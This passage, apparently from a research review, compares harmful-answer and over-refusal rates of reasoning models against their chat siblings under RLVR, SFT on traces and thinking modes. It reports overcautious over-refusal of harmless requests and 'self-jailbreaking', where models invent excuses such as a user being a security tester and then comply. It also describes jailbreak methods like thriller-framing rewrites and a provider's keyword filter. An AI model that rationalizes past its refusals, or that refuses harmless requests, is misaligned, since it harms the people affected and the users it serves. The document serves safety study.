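| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
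| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The fall in harmful answers comes entirely from the two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which rarely refused to begin with. Harmful answers became slightly more common in the other four, including all three that started as chat models. In the 32-billion-parameter model, almost all of the increase came from the largest prompt set, where the rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. That is about four standard errors, so it probably isn't noise. The effect is still much smaller than that of SFT, but "RLVR maintains safety" is a bit too strong for the models that were safest before training.

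A bigger problem is that training improved some models much more than others. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 13.3% before training. The RLVR version scored 16.7%, which is one more problem out of 30, while OpenThinker scored 60.0% and s1.1 scored 53.3%. A model that has hardly changed will keep most of its refusals. RLVR did greatly improve the base models' mathematics, but those models had never been through a chat model's refusal training. A fairer comparison would be to train one chat model both ways until the two versions were equally good at mathematics.

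Cho and colleagues also used unusual test conditions, giving every model a bare prompt ending in "Let's think step by step". They found that changing this template changed the harm scores, but varying the RLVR algorithm, the model size or the training task made little difference to the average harm score.

### Why rewards for correct answers might spare refusals

Cho and colleagues also argue theoretically that RLVR should do little damage. They treat each response to a prompt $x$ as following one of a finite number of paths $r$, each roughly a different way of approaching the answer. The starting model takes path $r$ with probability $p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)$. The path earns the reward with probability $g_x(r)$ and is safe with probability $s_x(r)$.

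RLVR tries to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. The best possible solution is

$$p^{*}(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g_x(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, training multiplies the probability of each path by exp(success/$\beta$). The model has the same paths available as before but takes the successful ones more often, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the shift larger. The resulting change in the probability of a safe response is

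$$\mathbb{E}_{p^{*}}[s_x] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[s_x] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big(s_x,\, e^{g_x/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{g_x/\beta}\big]}.$$

Safety therefore shifts only as far as safe paths tend to be successful or unsuccessful ones.

Suppose a model has two equally likely paths, one that always succeeds and one that always fails, and $\beta = 1$. The successful path gets a weight of $e \approx 2.72$ and the failing path a weight of 1, so the probability of the successful path rises from 0.50 to $2.72/3.72 \approx 0.73$. There are three cases to consider:

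- If only the successful path is safe, the safe share rises from 0.50 to 0.73.
- If only the failing path is safe, the safe share falls from 0.50 to 0.27.
- If both paths are safe half the time, the safe share stays at 0.50.

Cho and colleagues rely on the last case, in which safety and success are statistically independent, so the covariance is zero and RLVR does not change safety. For the other cases, they prove an upper limit on the change, $\sqrt{\chi^2(p^{*} \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})}$, which grows with the distance between the trained and starting models. In the example, the limit is 0.46 and the actual change is 0.23.

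### What the theorem doesn't cover

The argument depends almost entirely on the independence assumption, which won't always hold. Suppose a training setup rewards any program that runs, and a prompt requests malicious software. Working malicious programs would be rewarded and refusals would not, so RLVR would train the refusal away. Cho and colleagues expect well-designed rewards to avoid such cases, for example by giving no reward outside the intended tasks.

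The upper limit offers little protection either, because Cho and colleagues trained with very small values of $\beta$, 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. With $\beta = 0.001$, the successful path in the example gets a weight of $e^{1000}$ and the failing path all but disappears. If the failing path was the safe one, the model is now practically never safe. The upper limit on the change is then 1, which rules out nothing, since a probability can't change by more than 1. So the penalty probably isn't what kept the real models close to their starting points. Cho and colleagues also stopped training early, which may have mattered more.

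The most serious gap is that the theorem treats every prompt separately, although the same weights produce the answers to all of them. An update that improves algebra can therefore change how the model responds to the burglary request, and this kind of side effect was always the worry about reasoning training. The theorem excludes it because the formula for a prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt. Nobody rewards answers to the burglary request during mathematics training, so the theorem implies that the model will go on answering it exactly as before.

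Reinforcement learning can have large side effects on safety. Latif and colleagues tested five versions of Olmo 3 trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, each on a different kind of task. These models gave unsafe responses 10.3% to 55.7% of the time, compared with 39.0% for the base model.

A better argument that RLVR might be gentler than SFT is that the model learns from responses it wrote itself, so training can only strengthen something it already does. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes earlier safety training as a buffer, because if it has made harmful responses rare, reinforcement learning will seldom come across one to reward. In one training environment, two base models with 7 billion parameters learned much more harmful behavior than chat models of the same size, so the buffer came from safety training and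 not from size alone. But the effect of safety training also depended on the environment, so it may not protect a model in every case. SFT has no such buffer, because it trains the model on responses that another model wrote.

### Traces do more damage than solutions

SFT on reasoning traces trains a model both to imitate another model's writing and to reason at length. To separate these effects, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, made two training sets from 20,480 mathematics problems that Qwen3-32B had solved correctly. Both sets contained the problems and final worked solutions, but only one included the reasoning traces.

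They trained several base models on each set and then gave them harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, counting only answers that a judge gave the maximum harm score. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base:

| Training | Harmful answers | Responses with self-rationalization | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% | 14.7% |
| Solutions only | 23.3% | 31.0% | 17.0% |
| Traces and solutions | 53.7% | 67.3% | 66.0% |

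Imitating another model's solutions raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly, but imitating its reasoning traces more than doubled it. Harmful answers also increased much more with traces than without them in Qwen3-8B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B-Base. Both training sets covered the same mathematics, so the subject matter can't explain the difference.

Self-rationalization means the model's reasoning justifies helping, for example by treating the request as "for educational purposes". Before training, the models often gave a short refusal. Afterwards, a response might open with a warning, justify helping in the reasoning, and end with harmful details surrounded by caveats. During training with traces, rationalization and harmful answers rose together (a correlation of 0.98). That doesn't prove the rationalization caused the harmful answers, since both could increase as training goes on.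 Ren and colleagues suspect that the traces teach persistence. A model that has learned to look for ways around obstacles in mathematics problems may treat its own refusal as another obstacle.

This is the best evidence that long reasoning matters in its own right, but it has two limits. The starting models were base models, which refused some requests but hadn't been through a chat model's safety training. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same problems with GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, but they compared the results only on tests of ability. That model scored just 19.7% on AIME, so a comparison of refusals would have been unequal anyway.

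Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), whose OpenThoughts project built OpenThinker, fine-tuned a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on successive collections of reasoning traces about mathematics, programming and science. They measured harmful answers on the 400 requests in HarmBench and over-refusal on the 250 harmless ones in XSTest.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | Harmful answers | Over-refusal |
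|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | not listed | 14.5% | 4.4% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 36.8% | 4.4% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7% | 42.8% | 2.4% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 55.5% | 5.6% |

The last model, trained without safety data, gave harmful answers almost four times as often as the chat model. Over-refusal hardly changed, rising from 11 of the 250 harmless requests to 14, so the lost refusals didn't make the model more helpful on harmless requests.

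Guha and colleagues see a clear trade-off between reasoning and safety in these results. The three OpenThinker models get better at mathematics and less safe in the same order, but they also learned from different questions, and the last one had a different teacher model. The amount of training data doesn't reliably predict safety either. In tests by Cho and colleagues, s1.1, which learned from about 1,000 examples, gave harmful answers far more often than OpenThinker, which learned from 114,000.

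### The models still recognize harm

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that reasoning models can lose their refusals while still recognizing which requests are harmful. When asked to label harmful requests as safe or unsafe, the models chose "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time, but they often helped with those same requests when asked directly.

Yong and Bach call the failure self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies the kind of excuse a user would normally have to invent. When asked to plan the theft of customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses. In more than 85% of cases of self-jailbreaking, the trace had also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

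Yong and Bach searched the training examples behind s1.1 for phrases common in its excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. This doesn't fit a simple version of the imitation explanation, in which the student copies its teacher's bad arguments. The model seems to have learned a general way of reasoning from science problems and puzzles, and then applied it to harmful requests.

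Self-jailbreaking accounts for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so much of the loss of refusals has some other cause. The overall rates are also hard to compare across studies. Yong and Bach report that harmful answers rose from under 5% to between 60% and 95%, but they used a threshold of 2 on a five-point scale, while Ren and colleagues and Guha and colleagues counted only answers that scored 5 as harmful.

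They also found self-jailbreaking in two models trained to reason with reinforcement learning alone, UniReason and Nvidia's Nemotron. This is hard to reconcile with the small changes that Cho and colleagues found after RLVR. The amount of training might explain the difference, since Nvidia trained Nemotron for an unusually long time and Cho and colleagues stopped early. If so, RLVR looks safe mainly when training is short. No experiment has yet varied the amount of training while keeping everything else the same.

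### Putting the refusals back

A very small amount of safety data can prevent much of the damage. Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 from its original chat model, adding 50 examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 reasoning examples. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and was no worse at mathematics and science. In about 37% of its safe responses, the trace still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway.

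Those tests didn't measure over-refusal, which STAR-1 can increase. Fu and colleagues found that applying STAR-1 after reasoning training raised over-refusal in a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters from 1.6% to 36.4%. SafePath raised it to 41.2%, although Lee and colleagues had found that SafePath barely affected a distilled model of similar size. The increase evidently depends on the details of the model and the training.

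*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning repairs refusals better than SFT does. Both methods used the prompts from STAR-1. A reward model scored the responses during reinforcement learning, so it wasn't RLVR. Higher numbers are better throughout the table.

| Model | Repair | AttaQ (safety) | AIR-Bench (safety) | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
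| R1 distill, 7B | none | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| R1 distill, 7B | SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% | 47.5% |
| R1 distill, 7B | reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% | 58.3% |

Reinforcement learning made both models slightly safer than SFT did. SFT's larger weakness was that its results depended on the training data. Training on SafeChain, another safety dataset, reduced Qwen3-8B's score on AttaQ from 0.73 to 0.49. Training on STAR-1 raised the distilled model's score by 0.39 but raised that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues think STAR-1 suits models descended from R1 because R1 wrote its traces.

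Jia and colleagues also measured how uncertain the distilled model was about its next word at points where it wrote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively". On harmful requests, this uncertainty fell from 0.24 bits to 0.12 after SFT and to 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On mathematics, it fell from 3.12 bits to 2.73 after SFT but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning apparently stopped weighing alternatives on harmful requests but continued to weigh them on mathematics, which is roughly what a developer would want. However, AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe, and they report no test of whether the model refuses harmless requests.

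Reinforcement learning doesn't always repair a model's refusals. Latif and colleagues applied GRPO to VibeThinker-3B with a reward for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The unsafe rate went from 15.4% to 15.2%, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 93.0% to 88.0%. A different method reduced the unsafe rate to 9.9% and left mathematics accuracy almost unchanged at 92.5%. It makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores each one, and moves the model's weights toward the better copies while keeping them near their starting values. The two methods used different amounts of data and computation, so this isn't a fair comparison of the algorithms.

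*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests two reasons why GRPO can fail here. GRPO rewards each response relative to the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, so if the model always refuses a request for help with a burglary, or always gives a harmful answer, it learns nothing from that request. On hard prompts, training can also make harmful responses more varied without making them rarer. Newer methods also try to control over-refusal. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, rewards the model for recognizing that an alarming-looking request is harmless and answering it.

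### Reasoning, imitation or missing safety data

Learning to reason at length from another model's traces weakens refusals, at least in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Imitation by itself does not seem to be the main cause. When Ren and colleagues had models imitate thousands of solutions, there was little effect on safety, but safety fell when they added the reasoning traces. Their controlled experiment stopped at 20 billion parameters, and there seems to be no repeat of Cho and colleagues' comparison with larger models.

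It's much less clear whether training a model to reason with RLVR has the same effect. The chat models that kept most of their refusals after RLVR had also gained little in mathematics, and Yong and Bach found the problem in models trained by reinforcement learning alone. RLVR probably does less damage than SFT for the same amount of training, because the model learns from its own responses. But it may not do less damage for the same gain in reasoning, which is what a developer choosing between them would care about.

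Adding safety data is the easiest change for developers to make. Its omission explains why the damage remains in so many released models, given that 50 examples repaired most of it in s1.1. That small number fits Lee and colleagues' assumption that the models already know what counts as harmful and mostly need to act on it. The omission doesn't explain why traces do more damage than solutions, since neither of Ren and colleagues' training sets included safety data.

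## Released reasoning models compared with their chat siblings

Training experiments isolate one change at a time, mostly in small models. Released models have also had whatever safety training their developers chose, so comparing siblings shows the combined effect of all their training. In most open model families, the reasoning model gives harmful help more often than its chat sibling. OpenAI's reasoning models gave harmful help less often than its chat models until late 2025, when the chat models caught up.

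### The two branches of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 offers the best-matched pair of reasoning and chat models, because the Allen Institute released checkpoints from each stage of training along with the data. Latif and colleagues gave twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter model the same harmful requests, 436 from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. Each version responded to every request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers. The table gives the unsafe rates.

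| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| RL-Zero, mixed tasks | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| RL-Zero, programming | 25.7% | 32.8% |
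| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% |

Both branches ended up far safer than the base model. Think gave unsafe answers to 16 more SORRY-Bench requests and 67 more AILuminate requests than Instruct did. The 95% confidence intervals for these differences are 1.2 to 6.2 and 3.7 to 7.5 percentage points, respectively, so the gap is probably not due to chance. The gap is wider under SORRY-Bench's own judge model, which counts many more answers as harmful (24.1% for Instruct and 34.6% for Think).

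The gap was 5.9 and 9.0 points after SFT, widened slightly after DPO, and narrowed only during the final reinforcement learning. DPO raised the unsafe rate by 2.3 to 4.4 points in both the reasoning and chat branches, so reasoning can't explain that increase.

Latif and colleagues' sampling method may have put Think at a disadvantage, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Think and Instruct. They always took the model's most probable next token. Ettinger and colleagues had found that the Think models degenerate quickly when sampled with little randomness, and used a more random setting for their own safety tests. Think still trailed Instruct in those tests, and it reached a final answer on every request in Latif and colleagues' study.

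The differences in training data are a bigger obstacle. Think was trained on fewer safety examples than Instruct, and R1 generated the responses in them. The RL-Zero models were trained on different tasks, and their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench differ by as much as 45 points, so differences in data alone could have caused the gap of 4 to 6 points between Think and Instruct.

Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint and lowered its unsafe rates from 8.9% to 3.0% and from 13.8% to 4.8%. So learning to reason at length didn't leave the model permanently less safe. The improvement could have come from the extra safety examples or from answering without a reasoning trace, and comparing these checkpoints doesn't show which.

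### DeepSeek-R1 against V3

DeepSeek built R1 and its chat model V3 from the same base, which has 671 billion parameters. Published comparisons seem to disagree about which is safer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on 200 requests from HarmBench, with Llama Guard as the judge. R1 gave harmful answers to 30.0% of them and V3 to 18.0%. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the 5,694 requests in AirBench, which draws on government regulations and company policies, with GPT-4o as the judge. R1 gave safe answers to 51.6% of these and V3 to 38.8%.

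The table lists these results alongside those from Zhou and colleagues' cybersecurity tests and DeepSeek's own figures from *DeepSeek-R1*. For studies that report safety scores, the table shows 100 minus the score.

| Test | V3 unsafe | R1 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, 200 requests, Llama Guard | 18.0% | 30.0% |
| AirBench, GPT-4o | 61.2% | 48.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks, GPT-4o | 85.4% | 92.6% |
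| Misuse of a code interpreter, GPT-4o | 17.8% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek's HarmBench test, answer only | 33.0% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek's HarmBench test, trace shown | 33.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek's in-house questions | 17.6% | 25.2% |

AirBench is the only test in the table on which R1 did better, which may be partly due to the judging rule. Zhou and colleagues counted an AirBench answer as safe only if it contained nothing that helped with the harmful request. V3 failed that test 61.2% of the time, so it must have given many answers that were partly helpful. Llama Guard might have passed some of those, and the stricter rule would favor a model that refuses outright more often.

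The mix of topics matters at least as much. In Marjanović and colleagues' test, R1 gave 24 more harmful answers than V3. Half of that gap came from 28 requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave 13 harmful answers and V3 gave one. The two models were level on harassment. DeepSeek's in-house test of 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, also showed almost no difference on discrimination, with unsafe rates of 20.3% for V3 and 19.7% for R1. On illegal activity, though, R1's unsafe rate was 28.9% and V3's was 17.3%. Marjanović and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both found R1 worse than V3 on cybersecurity, although Zhou and colleagues found R1 safer overall on AirBench. R1 will therefore look worse on a benchmark heavy on weapons and hacking than on one that covers every rule in a company's terms of use.

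DeepSeek's HarmBench figures show the effect of scoring the trace. R1 trailed V3 by 32 points when scoring included the trace and by 9 when it covered only the answer. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak result to copyright requests, such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 would write out. Copyright is a real restriction, but violating it is much less serious than helping with chemical weapons.

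Results also depend on whether researchers test the model itself or DeepSeek's online service. The service compares each user's message with a list of keywords and sends any suspicious conversation to V3, whose output determines whether the service withdraws the reply. This filter raised R1's safety score on HarmBench from 35.0% to 89.3%. Without the filter, R1 had the highest unsafe rate of all the models in DeepSeek's comparison on questions about illegal behavior, so DeepSeek's claim that R1 does "exceptionally well" on them is true only with the filter.

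Jailbreaks widened the gap between R1's and V3's unsafe rates in one test and narrowed it in another. When DeepSeek combined its in-house questions with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates, V3's unsafe rate rose from 17.6% to 36.4%, and R1's from 25.2% to 85.9%. Marjanović and colleagues had R1 rewrite harmful requests, for instance as research for a thriller. These attacks raised the unsafe rate to 72.5% for R1 and 66.0% for V3. For Gemma-2-9B, a small chat model from Google, the rate rose from 0.5% to 73.0%. A chat model's low unsafe rate on plain requests therefore doesn't mean that its restrictions are more robust than a reasoning model's.

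An unsafe rate also doesn't measure how useful the harmful answers are, so reasoning can make failures more dangerous without raising the rate. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to carry out phishing attacks over several messages, and both V3 and R1 complied every time. A judge scored R1's social engineering at 2.89 out of 5 and V3's at 2.17. On AirBench requests where both models gave unsafe answers, R1's were generally more helpful to the person asking.

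The original R1 was probably less safe than V3 on technical requests and about as safe, or safer, on many others. This difference may have disappeared in later versions. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested later versions of both models on newly written harmful requests and found them almost level, at 30.8% for V3 and 30.0% for R1. These findings don't apply to Chinese political topics, which a later section covers.

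### Distilled models and the chat models behind them

The gaps are much larger for many distilled models. Jia and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with the same architecture, on a set of adversarial questions called AttaQ. A reward model scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer ones. The distilled model scored 0.35 on deception against the chat model's 0.91, 0.37 against 0.90 on harmful information, and 0.52 against 0.89 on explicit content. These are averages, so 0.35 doesn't mean 65% of the answers were harmful. Guha and colleagues tested the same two models on HarmBench and report that 30.5% of the distilled model's answers were harmful, compared with 14.5% of the chat model's.

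This distilled model never had the chat model's refusals, so reasoning training didn't remove them. DeepSeek made it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model that rarely refused in Cho and colleagues' tests even before reasoning training. The AttaQ gap therefore mostly reflects the chat model's safety training, which the distilled model didn't have.

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, avoid this problem by comparing distilled models with the chat models they were trained from. They measured how often each model refused harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, so higher numbers are safer. The plain requests came from StrongREJECT and the jailbreaks from WildJailbreak.

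| Model | Plain requests refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | 95.2% | 10.7% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 37.3% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | 95.0% | 13.3% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 49.4% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (chat) | 95.6% | 19.5% |
| R1 distill, Llama 70B | 89.2% | 28.3% |

The three Qwen-based reasoning models lost about half or more of their refusals, while the Llama-based one lost only 6 points. Zhou and colleagues tested the same Llama pair and found that the share of safe answers fell by a similar amount on AirBench, from 52.9% to 46.0%, but by much more on code interpreter misuse, from 70.4% to 43.2%. The Llama model may have kept more of its refusals because of its size, or because about a quarter of DeepSeek's distillation samples had nothing to do with reasoning and may have helped preserve the chat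 model's behavior.

The chat models rarely refused jailbreak prompts, so the reasoning models could hardly do worse, and the distilled Llama model did better than its chat sibling. The chat models' advantage is therefore mostly on plain requests.

Zhao and colleagues describe their results for models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families as a drawback of acquiring deliberative reasoning. But every before-and-after comparison in the table involves distillation. They also tested QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, but they had no earlier checkpoint to compare it with.

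A more recent pair shows a much smaller gap. Latif and colleagues compared VibeThinker-3B with Qwen2.5-3B, the instruction-tuned model it was built from, on 200 harmful requests with eight responses to each. The chat model's answers were unsafe 12.3% of the time and VibeThinker's 16.6%. VibeThinker's developers combined many training techniques, so it isn't clear which of them kept the gap small.

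### Models with safety trained into the reasoning

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, gave almost the opposite result. Zhou and colleagues tested it alongside the DeepSeek and Llama models. This table shows the share of safe responses.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B (chat) | V3 (chat) | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 52.9% | 38.8% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
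| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 82.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Phishing | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |

o3-mini was also the most cautious of the models on harmless requests. It fully refused 18 of the 250 in XSTest, while V3 refused 5 and R1 refused 8. That is a real cost, but far too small to account for a lead of 60 points or more on phishing and cyberattacks. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, used an automated testing tool and found 1.2% unsafe responses from o3-mini against 12% from the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1. Both models reason before they answer, so something other than reasoning must explain a tenfold difference.

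GPT-4o, OpenAI's chat model at the time, also trailed the company's reasoning models on safety. In DeepSeek's in-house test, GPT-4o had an unsafe rate of 22.0% and o1 had a rate of 9.0%. DeepSeek is a competitor, so OpenAI had no hand in choosing the questions. However, o1 gave a bare refusal to 50.4% of the questions, compared with 17.1% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek suspected that a strict filter outside the model produced many of o1's refusals. If so, the figures overstate how much o1 itself had learned.

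OpenAI's open models are useful here because anyone can run them without the company's filters. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even the smaller of the two outperformed GPT-4o on difficult conversations about violent crime. So not every small, freely available reasoning model refuses as weakly as the distilled R1 models.

### Chat and reasoning models in OpenAI's system cards

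With GPT-5, OpenAI began to release a fast chat model and a reasoning model under one name, and it trained both to give safe completions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that reasoning helps models follow its policies and resist attempts to bypass them. In its jailbreak tests, the reasoning model gave unsafe answers 0.1% to 0.5% of the time, depending on the topic, while the chat model did so 2.2% to 6.6% of the time.

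OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives results on harder tests for successive versions of its chat line, "Instant", and its reasoning line, "Thinking". The middle column below is a simple average over eleven categories of disallowed content, such as hate, self-harm and violent crime. OpenAI built the test behind that column from conversations its models had handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

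| Model | Disallowed content, unsafe | Jailbreaks, unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 18.0% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, November 2025 | 9.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 7.6% | 2.4% |

In August the chat model failed on jailbreaks twelve times as often as the reasoning model. Three months later the two lines were level. GPT-5.1 Instant was safer than GPT-5.1 Thinking in five of the eleven categories, including hate and harassment, and less safe in four, including violent and non-violent crime. Instant also did much better on conversations with users showing signs of psychosis or mania, where 88.3% of its responses were acceptable, compared with 68.4% for Thinking. OpenAI had worked particularly on such conversations that autumn, and the Instant line's score had risen from 25.1%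 to 94.4% between August and October.

GPT-5.1 Instant can decide to think before it responds, so it is no longer purely a chat model. This ability might explain the Instant line's final improvement on jailbreaks, from 15.0% to 2.4%. But the earlier fall from 31.7% to 15.0%, which closed more than half of the gap with GPT-5 Thinking, came before OpenAI gave the Instant line this ability.

Both lines stayed at about this level in the next release, with OpenAI reporting that GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking generally matched or beat their GPT-5.1 predecessors. By May 2026 the distinction between chat and reasoning models had largely disappeared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares the new model only with earlier Instant models and notes that it runs at "a low reasoning effort".

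### Why the direction differs between developers

Reasoning models did worse than their chat siblings in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, while OpenAI's reasoning models did better than their chat siblings through the summer of 2025. If reasoning by itself had a strong effect on refusals, it should have changed the results in the same direction in all of these families.

Safety training fits the pattern better than reasoning itself does. OpenThinker and s1.1 were trained on reasoning traces with little or no safety data and lost about half or more of their refusals. Olmo 3 Think had a good deal of safety data, though less than Olmo 3 Instruct, and scored a few points lower. OpenAI trained its reasoning models on a written policy, and they scored higher than its chat models. The chat models then closed more than half of that gap before they could reason.

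R1 is a less clear case. Marjanović and colleagues attribute its weaker safety to a lack of extensive safety training, but the last stage of R1's training included a safety reward. Either V3 had more or better safety training, or R1's reasoning training undid some of the effect of its safety training. Without V3's safety data, nobody outside DeepSeek can tell which.

The developers also differ in ways unrelated to safety data. Latif and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same requests as Olmo 3 and found unsafe rates of 2.5% to 5.5%, lower than for any of the small open models they tested. The two Claude models could think before answering, so reasoning is compatible with low unsafe rates. But all three models are also far more capable than the small open ones. About a fifth of GPT-5.5's responses were empty or blocked by the provider, and the researchers counted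 these as safe. SORRY-Bench's own judge ranked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a tiny chat model, as safer than all three.

Reasoning might still affect how much a model benefits from safety training. OpenAI's chat and reasoning models of August 2025 were both trained to give safe completions, but the reasoning model was far harder to jailbreak. A reasoning trace gives a model room to apply a policy it has learned, but also to reason its way into complying with a harmful request if it has learned none. That would explain why reasoning models are safer than their chat siblings at some developers and less safe at others. But OpenAI hasn't published how much safety training each model received, so its reasoning model may have been harder to jailbreak just because it received more.

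## The same model with thinking off, on or longer

If a model has a thinking mode, researchers can turn it on and off and compare the model with itself instead of with a related model. Because the weights stay the same, the comparison measures the effect of writing a reasoning trace before answering. Researchers can also cut a trace short or force it to continue.

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training, as Latif and colleagues point out. If that training weakened the model's refusals, it may have weakened them in both settings, in which case the comparison would show no difference.

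Turning thinking on can also change more than whether the model writes a reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a system prompt turns on extended thinking and sets the maximum number of thinking tokens, so the model gets different instructions in each mode. A developer may also have trained each mode on separate safety examples, and a gap between the modes could then reflect which one got more of them.

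### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Latif and colleagues gave four small Qwen3 models the same 1,636 harmful requests with thinking off and on, taking one response per request in each setting. The first columns of the table give the share of final answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged unsafe. The paired difference covers only requests that got an answer in both settings. The last two columns give two other judges' results, each covering only part of the requests.

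| Parameters | Off | On | Paired difference (95% interval) | SORRY-Bench's judge, off to on | Llama Guard 2, off to on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 (3.9 to 8.4) | 68.8% to 82.8% | 20.1% to 33.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 (7.1 to 11.4) | 50.6% to 72.8% | 9.3% to 21.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 (1.5 to 4.9) | 31.3% to 53.2% | 4.3% to 10.1% |
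| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 (0.1 to 3.4) | 37.1% to 58.6% | 3.6% to 9.1% |

Thinking raised the unsafe rate at every model size. The increase was significant in McNemar's test for the three smaller models (p < 0.001 for each) but not quite for the largest (p = 0.0535). The test uses only the requests whose outcome changed and checks whether more of them changed in one direction than chance would produce.

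The figures for the 8-billion-parameter model imply that turning thinking on changed about 112 requests from a safe answer to an unsafe one and about 84 from unsafe to safe. Thinking changed the outcome for roughly one request in eight, but most of those changes canceled out. Some of them were probably noise, because when Latif and colleagues ran an Olmo 3 checkpoint twice with identical settings, its unsafe rate differed by 0.6 points on one benchmark and 0.9 on the other.

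The gaps were much larger with the other two judges, so the small difference for the 8-billion-parameter model depends on the choice of judge. SORRY-Bench's judge may exaggerate the gap. In a separate test with reworded requests, it read the raw response, including the trace, for 11 of the 20 styles. If it also did so here, harmful material in the trace would count against the thinking setting, the only one with a trace. Haiku scored traces and answers separately, and counting harm in either place widened the gap to between 5.2 and 13.4 points, which was highly significant at all four sizes.

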